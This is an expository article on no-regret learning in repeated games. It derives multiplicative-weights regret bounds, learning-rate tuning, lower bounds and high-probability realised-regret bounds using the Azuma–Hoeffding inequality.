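# No-regret learning with multiplicative weights in repeated games, and how regret bounds combine with high-probability confidence bounds

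## Repeated games, regret and guarantees that hold with high probability

In a repeated game, the same players choose actions over many rounds, and each player's payoff in a round depends on what all of them chose. Commuters who pick a route to work every morning are playing one, since the travel time on a road depends on how many others take it. No-regret learning is a family of rules for playing such a game without knowing in advance how the payoffs work or what the other players intend. Over many rounds, a player who follows one of these rules does nearly as well as someone who always played the single action that was best in hindsight. The best-known rule, multiplicative weights (also called Hedge), keeps a weight on every action, shrinks the weights of actions that did badly, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

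That guarantee covers one learner. Many systems contain several, and they often must estimate their payoffs from noisy data. Each learner's regret bound and each estimate's confidence bound can fail with some small probability, so combining these bounds into a guarantee for the whole system takes further work.

### One player against a sequence of losses

Take N players and T rounds. In each round every player chooses one of K actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on all N choices. Economists usually work with payoffs. A payoff u in [0,1] becomes the loss 1 − u, and rescaling takes care of any other bounded range. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the K actions. Write pₜ for the learner's mixed strategy in round t, and aₜ for the action the learner draws from it. A round then runs as follows:

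1. The learner fixes pₜ, using only what earlier rounds revealed.
2. The other players choose their actions, possibly knowing pₜ.
3. The learner draws aₜ and suffers the loss.
4. The learner receives feedback.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, also let the environment know the learner's mixed strategy pₜ when it moves. This helps the environment less than it seems to, because an opponent who knows the learner's rule and has seen the feedback can compute pₜ anyway. The action drawn from pₜ stays hidden until everyone has moved.

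Once the other players' actions in round t are fixed, they affect the learner's losses only through the loss vector ℓₜ, whose entries ℓₜ(1), …, ℓₜ(K) are the losses that each of the K actions would have brought. In rock-paper-scissors, with loss ½ for a tie, an opponent who plays paper gives the learner the vector (1, ½, 0) for rock, paper and scissors. However many opponents there are, their actions determine a single vector in each round, so a guarantee that holds for every sequence of vectors in [0,1]ᴷ holds in every game with K actions, whoever the other players are. The literature calls whatever produces the vectors the adversary, although it may be indifferent to the learner. Xu and Zhao (2020) point out in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that a player in this position need not even know that opponents exist.

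Feedback comes in two main kinds. Under full information the learner sees the whole vector ℓₜ after the round, while under bandit feedback it sees only ℓₜ(aₜ), the loss of the action it played. A driver who hears traffic reports for every road has something like full information, and one who knows only how long their own trip took has bandit feedback.

### External regret

The external regret of a learner after T rounds is

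Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a),

the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. A learner has no regret, in the technical sense, if this quantity divided by T tends to zero as T grows, whatever the loss vectors.

Suppose that over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where losing a round counts as a loss of 1 and a tie as ½, the opponent plays rock 60 times and paper and scissors 20 times each. Always playing rock would have given a total loss of 60 × ½ + 20 = 50, always paper 20 × ½ + 20 = 30, and always scissors 60 + 20 × ½ = 70. A learner whose total loss was 37 therefore has regret 7. The minmax strategy, which is the standard recommendation in classical game theory, plays each action a third of the time and has an average total loss of 50 against any opponent. The learner did better because the opponent was exploitable. Freund and Schapire give this as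 one reason to learn instead of solving the game once. Their other reasons are that the game may be unknown or too large to solve.

External regret holds the opponents' actual moves fixed, so it doesn't account for how they would have responded to a different policy. If the learner had played paper 100 times, for example, the opponent might well have stopped playing rock.

The best sequence of actions, free to change every round, is a stronger benchmark than the best single fixed action. Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that a learner cannot guarantee matching it, even by randomising. In each round, the adversary can assign loss 0 to the action with the smallest probability in pₜ and loss 1 to all the others. The smallest probability is at most 1/K, so the learner's expected loss is at least 1 − 1/K per round, while the best sequence in hindsight has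 zero loss. However, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) show in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that a learner can compete with every sequence made of at most k constant stretches, provided that k ln T grows more slowly than T.

### Why the learner must randomise

A learner who follows a deterministic rule has no hidden draw. The adversary can run the same rule, work out the next action, and put loss 1 on that action and 0 on the other K − 1. The learner then loses 1 in every round, T in total. Since exactly one action per round carries a loss, the totals of the K actions add up to T, and the smallest of them is at most T/K. The regret is therefore at least

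T − T/K = T(1 − 1/K).

With four actions and 1,000 rounds, that is 750. It grows in proportion to T, so a deterministic rule cannot be no-regret in this setting.

Natural rules fail this way on simple sequences. One such rule is following the leader, which means playing whichever action has the smallest total loss so far (in games, this is fictitious play). Suppose two actions have losses (½, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After the first round, the leader is always the action about to lose, so the rule loses 1 in every round after the first, while each action loses only about T/2 in total. This example is slightly modified from one in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, with unequal losses in the first round so that ties never arise.

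Weighting the experts does not prevent a deterministic learner from making twice as many mistakes as the best expert. The weighted majority algorithm predicts a yes-or-no event by following the side with the larger total weight, then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − ε. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove that with K experts it makes at most 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln K)/ε mistakes, where m is the number made by the best expert. By the argument above, no deterministic learner can avoid the leading factor of 2, because with two experts who always disagree, an adversary can make it wrong T times while the better expert is wrong at most T/2 times. Predicting at random, in proportion to the weights, removes this factor.

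The same attack causes an expected loss of only 1/K per round against a learner who plays all K actions with equal probability. But playing uniformly forever also fails, because if one action always has loss 0 and the rest have loss 1, the learner's expected loss is 1 − 1/K every round. The learner has to move probability towards good actions, but slowly enough that its next action does not become predictable. In multiplicative weights, the learning rate η sets that speed.

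The exception is when the learner can split a decision among the options instead of drawing one at random, as when dividing money among several funds. Its loss is then exactly the weighted average of the options' losses. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) starts from a problem of this kind, apportioning resources among a set of options. In most games, a player has to draw a single action, so the loss is random.

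### Opponents who react, and three versions of regret

When the learner draws actions at random, it matters whether the adversary can react to the draws. An oblivious adversary fixes all T loss vectors before the game starts. An adaptive adversary chooses ℓₜ as a function of the learner's past actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, but not of the current draw aₜ. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who call adaptive adversaries "nonoblivious", consider the oblivious model reasonable for weather forecasting but not for the stock market. In a game between several learners, each is an adaptive adversary to the others.

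Regret now has three versions, which are the same in simple cases but differ in others. Below, pₜ·ℓₜ stands for Σₐ pₜ(a)ℓₜ(a), the average loss of the mixed strategy in round t, and E stands for the expected value.

| Version | Formula | Where chance enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realised regret | Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a) | Through every draw, and through the adversary's reactions to earlier draws |
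| Expected-play regret | Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a) | Only through the effect of earlier draws on later rounds |
| Pseudo-regret | maxₐ E[Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(a)] | Nowhere: it is a single number |

Realised regret is measured on the actions the learner actually played. Expected-play regret is easier to bound because it averages over the learner's random draw in each round. Pseudo-regret is weaker still, because it compares the learner with the action that is best on average over all possible runs, which may not be the best action in the run that occurred.

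A small example shows how pseudo-regret, expected-play regret and realised regret differ. Suppose a learner plays each of two actions with probability ½ in every round. In the first round, the adversary gives both actions a loss of ½. In each later round, it gives a loss of 1 to the action the learner drew in the previous round and 0 to the other. Over 10,000 rounds, each action has an expected total loss of 5,000, and so does the learner, so the pseudo-regret is 0. In any single run, however, one action has a lower total than the other by chance, on average about 40 below 5,000. The learner's expected-play loss is exactly 5,000, so the expected-play regret averages about 40. Realised regret has the same average but varies more, because the learner's own total has a standard deviation of about 50.

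Against an oblivious adversary, pseudo-regret equals expected realised regret, because the loss vectors are fixed and the same action is best in every run. Xu and Zhao take the maximum outside the expectation, but the order makes no difference in their case because they define regret for a fixed sequence of the other players' actions. When opponents react, a bound on pseudo-regret is strictly weaker than a bound on expected realised regret.

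### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

A high-probability regret bound has this form: for every strategy of the adversary,

P(realised regret ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ,

where B depends on T, K and δ. The number δ is the failure probability, the allowed chance that the bound does not hold. The probability is over the learner's draws and, where payoffs are noisy, over the noise. With δ = 0.01, if the learner played the whole T-round game over and over with fresh randomness, regret would exceed B in at most about one game in a hundred. The bound puts no limit on the regret in that one game, apart from the trivial limit T. It also concerns the end of round T only, and a claim about every round at once needs a further argument.

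A regret bound B that holds with probability at least 1 − δ also gives a bound on expected regret. Regret never exceeds T, so expected regret is at most B + δT, and choosing δ = 1/T makes the second term 1.

A learner can have low expected regret and still fail badly in some runs. Suppose a learner's regret over T = 10,000 rounds is 0 in 99% of runs and 10,000 in the remaining 1%. Its expected regret is 100, which is √T, a respectable rate. If 100 such learners run independently, the chance that at least one has regret of 10,000 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though every learner meets its guarantee in expectation.

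If only the sum of the regrets matters, bounds on expected regret are enough, because expectations add whether or not the learners are independent. Proofs about systems of learners usually need every learner's regret to be within its bound and every estimated payoff to be within its error band in the same run. Bounds on expectations don't guarantee this, but bounds on the probability of failure can show that it holds with high probability, because the chance that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing (the union bound).

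*Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies repeated games in which statistical tests compare players' observed action frequencies with a target mixed strategy. With N players and K actions there are KN frequencies to check, and honest players should pass all the checks with probability at least 1 − q. The proof therefore allows each frequency a failure probability of q/(KN), which gives an error band of √(ln(2KN/q)/(2t₀)) after t₀ observations. For five players, four actions, q = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, the band is about 0.058, compared with about 0.043 for a single frequency checked alone at the same q. Checking twenty frequencies instead of one widens the band by only about a third because the number of frequencies enters the formula through a logarithm.

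### Where the ideas came from

Fictitious play dates from the early 1950s, and the first rules with a no-regret guarantee followed within a few years. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits David Blackwell and James Hannan with designing them and states that any rule with this guarantee must sometimes randomise.

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied games whose payoffs are vectors. That paper led to the theory of approachability, which describes when a player can steer the long-run average payoff vector into a chosen set. Minimizing regret is a problem of this kind. The vector has one coordinate for each action, recording how much more the learner has lost than that action would have, and the target is the set where no coordinate is positive. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) shows how to convert algorithms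 for either problem into algorithms for the other, and *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) extends the equivalence to gradient equilibrium, a newer goal in online learning.

Hannan published the work on repeated play in 1957. At each stage, Hannan's strategy plays a smoothed version of the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, and its average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T uniformly over the opponent's moves (Gilliland, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*). Few people noticed the work, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest in *A Conversation with James Hannan* that its cryptic writing and notation may have been to blame. They also describe how computer scientists rediscovered the significance of the results in the 1990s. The name "Hannan consistency" came later, and means that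 average realised regret is at most zero in the limit, with probability 1.

By then, machine learning researchers had reached similar results by studying prediction. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised weighted majority to combine the predictions of experts, and Freund and Schapire adapted its multiplicative update to general decisions with bounded losses, which gave Hedge. In their paper on games, Freund and Schapire then used essentially the same algorithm to play a matrix game repeatedly. Their method needs only the losses observed in each round, whereas Hannan's required knowing the entire game matrix. Their analysis also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem. They note that two economists, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, independently proposed an equivalent algorithm with a slightly weaker bound.

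## The multiplicative-weights update and the proof of its regret bound

Multiplicative weights is simple enough to run by hand. The learner picks a learning rate η > 0 and gives each of the K actions a weight of 1. In every round t it then does the following:

1. Add up the weights wₜ(a) to get the total Wₜ.
2. Set pₜ(a) = wₜ(a)/Wₜ for each action a, and draw an action from this mixed strategy.
3. Observe the whole loss vector ℓₜ.
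4. Multiply every action's weight by exp(−ηℓₜ(a)), whether or not the learner played that action.

An action with loss 0 keeps its weight, and when η = 0.1, an action with loss 1 has its weight reduced by about 10%. After several rounds, an action's weight is exp(−η × its total loss), so the learner only has to store K running totals. If two actions' totals differ by D, the one with the lower total is e^(ηD) times as likely to be played. Adding the same constant to every action's loss in a round doesn't change the probabilities, because all the weights are multiplied by the same factor. For the same reason, a player who uses payoffs u instead of losses can multiply the weights by exp(ηu) and get the same probabilities.

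Arora and colleagues mostly use the factor 1 − ηℓₜ(a) instead of the exponential. The two factors are nearly equal when η is small, and the analyses are similar.

### Four rounds by hand

The table shows a game of rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.5 against an opponent who plays rock, rock, scissors, rock. Triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors, and the weights are those at the start of each round.

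| Round | Loss vector | Weights | Probabilities | Expected loss | Running regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (½, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | (½, 0, 1) | 0.779, 1, 0.607 | 0.326, 0.419, 0.254 | 0.418 | 0.918 |
| 3 | (0, 1, ½) | 0.607, 1, 0.368 | 0.307, 0.506, 0.186 | 0.600 | 0.517 |
| 4 | (½, 0, 1) | 0.607, 0.607, 0.287 | 0.404, 0.404, 0.191 | 0.393 | 0.910 |

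In round 1 rock had a loss of ½, so its weight fell to e^(−0.25) = 0.779, while paper had no loss and kept its weight of 1. The running regret is the expected-play regret up to and including each round. It fell in round 3 because paper, the best action until then, had a loss of 1, while the learner had only about half its probability on paper. After four rounds the learner's total loss is 1.910 and paper's is 1.

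### The proof

The proof tracks the sum of the actions' weights. If some action has done well, this total can't be small, because it includes that action's weight. But the learner plays each action in proportion to its weight, so the total shrinks whenever the learner does badly. The learner therefore cannot do much worse than the best single action.

Write L(a) = Σₜ ℓₜ(a) for the total loss of action a over the T rounds, and V for the total weight after the last round, so that V = Σₐ exp(−ηL(a)). The total weight at the start is K. Since V is at least as large as any one of its terms, every action a satisfies

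ln(V/K) ≥ −ηL(a) − ln K.

For the other direction, look at one round. The total weight changes by the factor

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−ηℓₜ(a)),

which is the expected value of exp(−ηX) when X is the loss of an action drawn from pₜ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this quantity. For any random X between 0 and 1,

ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −ηE[X] + η²/8.

To prove the lemma, let F(s) = ln E[exp(−sX)]. Then F(0) = 0 and F′(0) = −E[X], and F″(s) is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(−sX) and rescaled. Since X lies between 0 and 1, it is always within ½ of ½, so its variance is at most ¼ under any distribution. Taylor's theorem then gives F(η) ≤ −ηE[X] + (η²/2) × ¼, which is the lemma. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove it for a general interval [a, b], where the last term becomes η²(b − a)²/8.

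The expected value of X here is pₜ·ℓₜ, the learner's average loss in the round. Adding up the logarithms of the T factors therefore gives

ln(V/K) ≤ −η Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ + η²T/8.

Putting the lower and upper bounds together and dividing by η yields

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − L(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8 for every action a.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, ln(V/K) is −0.873, which lies between the lower bound of −1.599 and the upper bound of −0.830. The actual regret is 0.910, below the regret bound of 2.447.

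Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 8*, organizes the same proof around the mix loss, −(1/η) ln Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−ηℓₜ(a)). The learner's total mix loss exceeds the best action's total loss by at most (ln K)/η, however long the game lasts. The learner's actual loss in each round is the average pₜ·ℓₜ, which exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8.

Two simple sequences show that both terms of the bound reflect regret the learner can actually incur. If one action always has loss 0 and all the others always have loss 1, the learner loses about (ln K)/η in total before nearly all its probability has moved to the good action. A larger η reduces this loss. The ηT/8 term appears in the sequence on which following the leader fails, where the losses are (½, 0) and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After the first round, the two actions' total losses always differ by ½, and the action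 with the lower total is the one that loses next. Multiplicative weights gives that action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−η/2)), or about ½ + η/8, so the learner loses about η/8 more per round than either action does on average, and a smaller η reduces this excess.

### Every loss sequence and every action

The proof is deterministic, so the inequality holds with no failure probability for every loss sequence, even if an adversary sees pₜ before choosing ℓₜ. The losses need not be independent across rounds or follow any pattern.

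The inequality also holds for all K actions at once, because the same total weight V appears in the lower bound for each. The learner therefore does not need to know which action will be best, and comparing the learner with all K actions requires no union bound. Averaging the K inequalities with the probabilities of any fixed mixed strategy q shows that q does no better than the best single action.

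The bound applies to expected-play regret because it uses the average losses pₜ·ℓₜ. Randomly drawing actions adds a term of order √T to realised regret.

### Choosing the learning rate

The sum (ln K)/η + ηT/8 is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

η = √(8 ln K / T),

and the bound is then

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − minₐ L(a) ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

Dividing the regret bound by T gives an average regret of at most √(ln K / (2T)), which tends to zero as T grows, so the rule is no-regret. Playing (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds is enough to bring the average regret to at most ε.

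With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or about 0.011 per round. With 1,000 actions the bound rises only to 186, and with a million actions to 263. This slow growth makes the method useful when the actions are strategies or forecasting rules, since there may be very many of them. Storing and updating a weight for each can become the harder problem.

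The learner does not need a precise value of η. Using c times the best value multiplies the bound by (c + 1/c)/2, so an η that is twice or half the best value increases the bound by 25%. If η is off by a factor of 10, the bound is about five times as large.

Other texts state the bound with different constants, partly because they assume different ranges of losses. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gets √(2T ln K) for losses between −1 and 1. This is twice the bound above because the range is twice as wide. Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 6*, also assumes losses between −1 and 1 but gets 2√(T ln K), using the factor 1 − ηℓₜ(a) and a simpler estimate. If losses lie in an interval of length M, the learner should divide η by M, and the regret bound grows by a factor of M.

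### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best η depends on T, which a player may not know in advance. A simple remedy is the doubling trick. The learner splits time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds. At the start of each period it resets all the weights to 1 and chooses the η that suits the length of that period. Within each period, the best action of the whole game has at least as much loss as the best action of that period, so the total regret is at most the sum of the periods' regrets. If the game ends during a period of length 2ᵐ, this sum is at most

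√(ln K / 2) × (1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2ᵐ)) ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1)) × √(T ln K / 2),

because T is at least 2ᵐ. The factor √2/(√2 − 1) is about 3.41.

The doubling trick discards everything the learner has learned each time it restarts. A smoother method gradually lowers the learning rate ηₜ as the game goes on. In round t, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to exp(−ηₜ × the action's total loss so far). For ηₜ = √(8 ln K / t), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret is at most 2√(T ln K / 2) + √(ln K / 8).

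A short variant of the potential proof gives a slightly better constant. Let Lₜ(a) be the total loss of action a after t rounds, and define

Gₜ(η) = (1/η) ln[(1/K) Σₐ exp(−ηLₜ(a))].

For fixed totals, Gₜ(η) never decreases as η increases. (It is the logarithm of a power mean of the numbers exp(−Lₜ(a)), and power means increase with their exponent.) Lowering the learning rate between rounds therefore cannot raise G, and Hoeffding's lemma covers the change within a round:

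Gₜ(ηₜ) ≤ Gₜ₋₁(ηₜ) − pₜ·ℓₜ + ηₜ/8 ≤ Gₜ₋₁(ηₜ₋₁) − pₜ·ℓₜ + ηₜ/8.

G starts at 0. After T rounds, with a final learning rate η′, it is at least −L(a) − (ln K)/η′ for every action a. Adding up the rounds gives

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − L(a) ≤ (ln K)/η′ + (1/8) Σₜ ηₜ.

Let ηₜ = 2√(ln K / t). Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, each term on the right is at most ½√(T ln K), and the regret is at most √(T ln K). This is √2 times the bound for a known T, and it holds after every round. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 152 for this schedule, 366 for doubling, and 107 when the learner knows T.

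Both methods still set η for the worst case. AdaHedge, which Orabona describes, sets η from the losses instead. It keeps a running total of the gaps between the average loss and the mix loss, and lowers η only as that total grows. On easy sequences the gaps are small, so η stays high and the learner settles quickly on a good action. AdaHedge also doesn't require the range of the losses in advance. Its worst-case constant is larger, but Orabona warns against choosing algorithms by their worst-case guarantees alone, because two algorithms with the same guarantee can perform very differently in practice.

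### A better bound when some action does well

Suppose all losses are 0 or 1 and the learner knows that one of K forecasters never makes a mistake. The learner can follow the majority of the forecasters who have not yet been wrong. Each time it errs, at least half of the remaining forecasters drop out, so it makes at most log₂ K mistakes, however long the game lasts. This suggests that regret should depend on the loss of the best action and not only on T.

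Multiplicative weights has this property, and the proof changes in only one place. Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest possible variance, but a loss that is usually near 0 varies much less. Since the exponential function is convex, its graph lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends of an interval, so for x between 0 and 1

exp(−ηx) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η))x.

Write ε = 1 − e^(−η), the fraction of its weight that an action loses when its loss is 1. Averaging over pₜ, and using ln(1 − z) ≤ −z, gives

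ln(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ) ≤ −ε pₜ·ℓₜ.

Adding up the rounds and combining with the same lower bound as before gives

ε Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ ≤ ηL* + ln K,

where L* = minₐ L(a) is the total loss of the best action. Here η = ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is at most ε/(1 − ε). Dividing by ε yields the small-loss bound:

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ ≤ L*/(1 − ε) + (ln K)/ε.

The number of rounds no longer appears explicitly in the bound. For a fixed ε, the learner's loss is at most a constant factor times the best action's loss, plus a fixed term of (ln K)/ε. This form is useful in proofs where a small percentage of extra loss is acceptable but a term that grows with √T is not.

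A learner who knows L* can do better by tuning η to it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set η = ln(1 + r) with r = √(2 ln K / L*). Using the inequality η ≤ (e^η − e^(−η))/2, they replace ηL*/ε by the slightly larger L*(1 + r/2). The remaining part, (ln K)/ε, equals ln K + (ln K)/r. The terms L*r/2 and (ln K)/r both equal √(L* ln K / 2), so

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − L* ≤ √(2L* ln K) + ln K.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, if the best action's total loss is 50, this bound is 17.5 instead of 107. The learning rate η that achieves it is about 0.27, six times the worst-case value. When L* is unknown, the learner can base η on the loss of the best action so far, which roughly doubles the bound's leading term.

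Choosing a large η without knowing anything about L* is risky. With η = 1, the learner's loss is at most 1.58 × (L* + ln K), which limits the regret to about 33 if L* = 50 but only to about 2,900 if L* = 5,000.

### No rule can do better in the worst case

To see that √(T ln K / 2) is the best possible bound, suppose the adversary tosses a separate fair coin for every action in every round and gives the action a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. No learner can predict the coins, so every learner has an expected total loss of T/2. The best action in hindsight has a lower expected loss because it is the luckiest of the K actions.

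Each action's total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, and for large T it is approximately normal. The largest of K independent standard normal variables averages about √(2 ln K) when K is large. The luckiest action's total is therefore about

T/2 − (√T/2) × √(2 ln K) = T/2 − √(T ln K / 2),

and the learner's expected regret is about √(T ln K / 2), which is the upper bound, constant included. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi make this precise by letting first T and then K go to infinity.

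An adversary can force this much regret even without reacting to the learner. If the expected regret is this large on average over random loss sequences, some fixed sequence must cause at least as much. This applies to every learning rule, however much computation it uses.

For small K, the lower bound from coin-flip losses is below the upper bound. With 10 actions, the largest of the normal variables averages 1.54, which is less than √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds of coin-flip losses is at least about 77, while the upper bound is 107. Arora and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(T ln K) for finite T, with a much smaller constant. Every action loses at least T/4 on their hard sequences, so their result doesn't contradict the small-loss bound.

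The ln K can also come from a more structured adversary. Koolen starts with two actions, where some adversary can force a regret of c√T for a constant c, and extends this to K actions by dividing the game into log₂ K stages. In each stage, the adversary splits the actions into two halves, treats each half as a single action, and forces a regret of c√(T/log₂ K) against the better half. If the actions are labelled in binary and each stage splits them by a different digit, some action is in the better half in every stage. The learner's regret against that action is log₂ K × c√(T/log₂ K) = c√(T log₂ K).

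All these constructions use losses that no rule can predict. Losses produced by other learners are often more predictable, and then regret can grow more slowly than √T.

### Multiplicative weights as optimisation with an entropy penalty

Following the leader minimises q·L over all mixed strategies q, where L is the vector of the actions' total losses so far, and its choice can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the totals. One way to prevent such jumps is to add a penalty for concentrated strategies. The entropy of a mixed strategy, H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) ln q(a), measures how spread out it is. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln K when all K actions are equally likely. Suppose, then, that the learner minimises

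q·L − (1/η)H(q).

The solution is exactly multiplicative weights. To check this, let p be the strategy proportional to exp(−ηL(a)), and let V = Σₐ exp(−ηL(a)) be the total weight. The relative entropy of q from p, written KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)), is never negative and equals 0 only when q = p. Substituting the formula for p and rearranging gives

ηq·L − H(q) = KL(q‖p) − ln V.

Only the relative entropy on the right depends on q, so the minimum is at q = p. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) both present the rule as an instance of this general approach, called follow-the-regularised-leader, in which other penalties give other algorithms.

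The minimum value of this optimisation problem is −ln V, the negative of the logarithm of the total weight used in the proof. The penalty also accounts for the (ln K)/η term in the regret bound, since ln K is the largest difference in entropy between two strategies and 1/η is the weight on the penalty. The learning rate η sets how strongly past losses affect the strategy. As η grows, the rule approaches following the leader, and as η approaches 0, it approaches playing uniformly in every round. For values in between, one round can multiply or divide an action's probability by at most e^η.

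The identity also improves the regret bound for some comparisons. Because relative entropy is never negative, ln V ≥ −ηq·L + H(q) for every mixed strategy q. Using this as the lower bound in the potential proof gives

Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − Σₜ q·ℓₜ ≤ (ln K − H(q))/η + ηT/8.

If q spreads its probability evenly over m actions, then H(q) = ln m, so ln K − H(q) = ln(K/m). If 100 of 1,000 actions are equally good, spreading q over them makes this term ln 10 ≈ 2.3, compared with ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 if q puts all its probability on one action.

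The update also has a round-by-round form, called mirror descent. The next strategy pₜ₊₁ is the q that minimises ηq·ℓₜ + KL(q‖pₜ), which balances low loss in the latest round against staying close to the current strategy. With a fixed η, mirror descent produces the same strategies as the version based on total losses, but the two can differ when η changes over time. Orabona points out that the usual guarantee for mirror descent then involves the largest possible relative entropy between two strategies, which is infinite because an action's probability can be arbitrarily close to 0. The guarantee for the version based on total losses instead involves the range of the entropy, which is only ln K, so a learner who does not know T should recompute its weights from the total losses with the current ηₜ.

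## From average loss to actual loss against an opponent who reacts

The regret bound for multiplicative weights concerns the average losses pₜ·ℓₜ, but a player suffers the losses of the actions it actually draws. Write

Dₜ = ℓₜ(aₜ) − pₜ·ℓₜ

for the luck of round t, which is positive when the draw was worse than average. The best action's total loss is the same in both versions of regret, so

realised regret = expected-play regret + (D₁ + … + D_T).

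Expected-play regret is at most √(T ln K / 2) in every run, which leaves only the total luck to bound.

### Luck that averages out

Given everything that happened before the draw in round t, including the other players' choices for that round, pₜ and ℓₜ are fixed and only the learner's draw is random. The expected value of ℓₜ(aₜ) over that draw is pₜ·ℓₜ, so the expected value of Dₜ is zero. This makes Dₜ a martingale difference, which is a random quantity whose expected value is zero given everything that happened before it.

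The Dₜ need not be independent, because an opponent can respond to the learner's good luck by giving all actions the same loss from then on, which makes every later Dₜ zero. But the opponent cannot make the next draw unlucky on average.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality turns this into a bound. If each Dₜ has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of length 1 that the past determines, then for every x > 0

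P(D₁ + … + D_T ≥ x) ≤ exp(−2x²/T).

The proof reuses Hoeffding's lemma. With the past fixed, the lemma gives E[exp(λDₜ)] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every λ > 0. Averaging over the last round first, then the one before it, and so on back to the first, multiplies T such factors:

E[exp(λ(D₁ + … + D_T))] ≤ exp(λ²T/8).

A non-negative random quantity with mean M reaches c with probability at most M/c (Markov's inequality). The sum therefore reaches x with probability at most exp(λ²T/8 − λx), and setting λ = 4x/T gives the inequality.

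Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives x = √(T ln(1/δ)/2). This yields the realised-regret bound that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove for multiplicative weights with η = √(8 ln K / T). With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a) ≤ √(T ln K / 2) + √(T ln(1/δ) / 2).

With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the two terms are 107 and 152, so realised regret is at most 259, or 0.026 per round. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the second term only to 263. In bad cases, the second term is fairly close to the deviation that actually occurs. If the learner tosses a fair coin between a loss of 0 and a loss of 1 in every round, its total loss has a standard deviation of 50 and exceeds its expected value by more than about 116 in 1% of runs.

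### Why the number of actions does not enter the second term

The learner is competing with K actions, and it might seem that the luck in each of the K comparisons needs its own bound. That would replace ln(1/δ) by ln(K/δ) and raise 152 to 186 in the example. But the learner's luck is the same whichever action it is compared with. For any action a,

[ℓₜ(aₜ) − ℓₜ(a)] − [pₜ·ℓₜ − ℓₜ(a)] = Dₜ,

and a has dropped out. One bound on one sum covers all K comparisons, because the bound on expected-play regret already holds for every action at once with no chance of failure.

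The argument holds however the opponent picks ℓₜ, as long as the opponent does not know the round-t draw when making that choice. It therefore covers an adaptive adversary.

No learner can guarantee low realised regret against an opponent who sees aₜ before choosing the losses. The opponent can put loss 1 on the drawn action and 0 on the others, just as it could against a deterministic learner, which forces a realised regret of at least T(1 − 1/K). Every difference Dₜ between actual and expected loss is then 1 − pₜ(aₜ), which is never negative, so the differences do not cancel over time. Expected-play regret still obeys its bound, but it no longer reflects the losses the learner suffers.

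The same step works for other learning rules. In follow the perturbed leader, which goes back to Hannan, the learner adds a random number between 0 and √(TK) to each action's total loss and plays the action with the smallest result. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that its expected regret against a fixed sequence is at most 2√(TK). The learner's action probabilities depend only on the opponents' past moves, not on its own past draws, so the same bound holds for regret measured in average loss when the opponents react. The realised regret is then at most 2√(TK) + √(T ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 − δ.

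### A sharper bound when losses are small

If the best action has a total loss of at most 50 in 10,000 rounds, a learner who knows this has an expected-play regret of at most 17.5. Adding the Azuma–Hoeffding term of 152 to account for random draws would raise the bound to 169.5. The term is this large because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible in every round, but the losses of a learner that rarely loses anything hardly vary.

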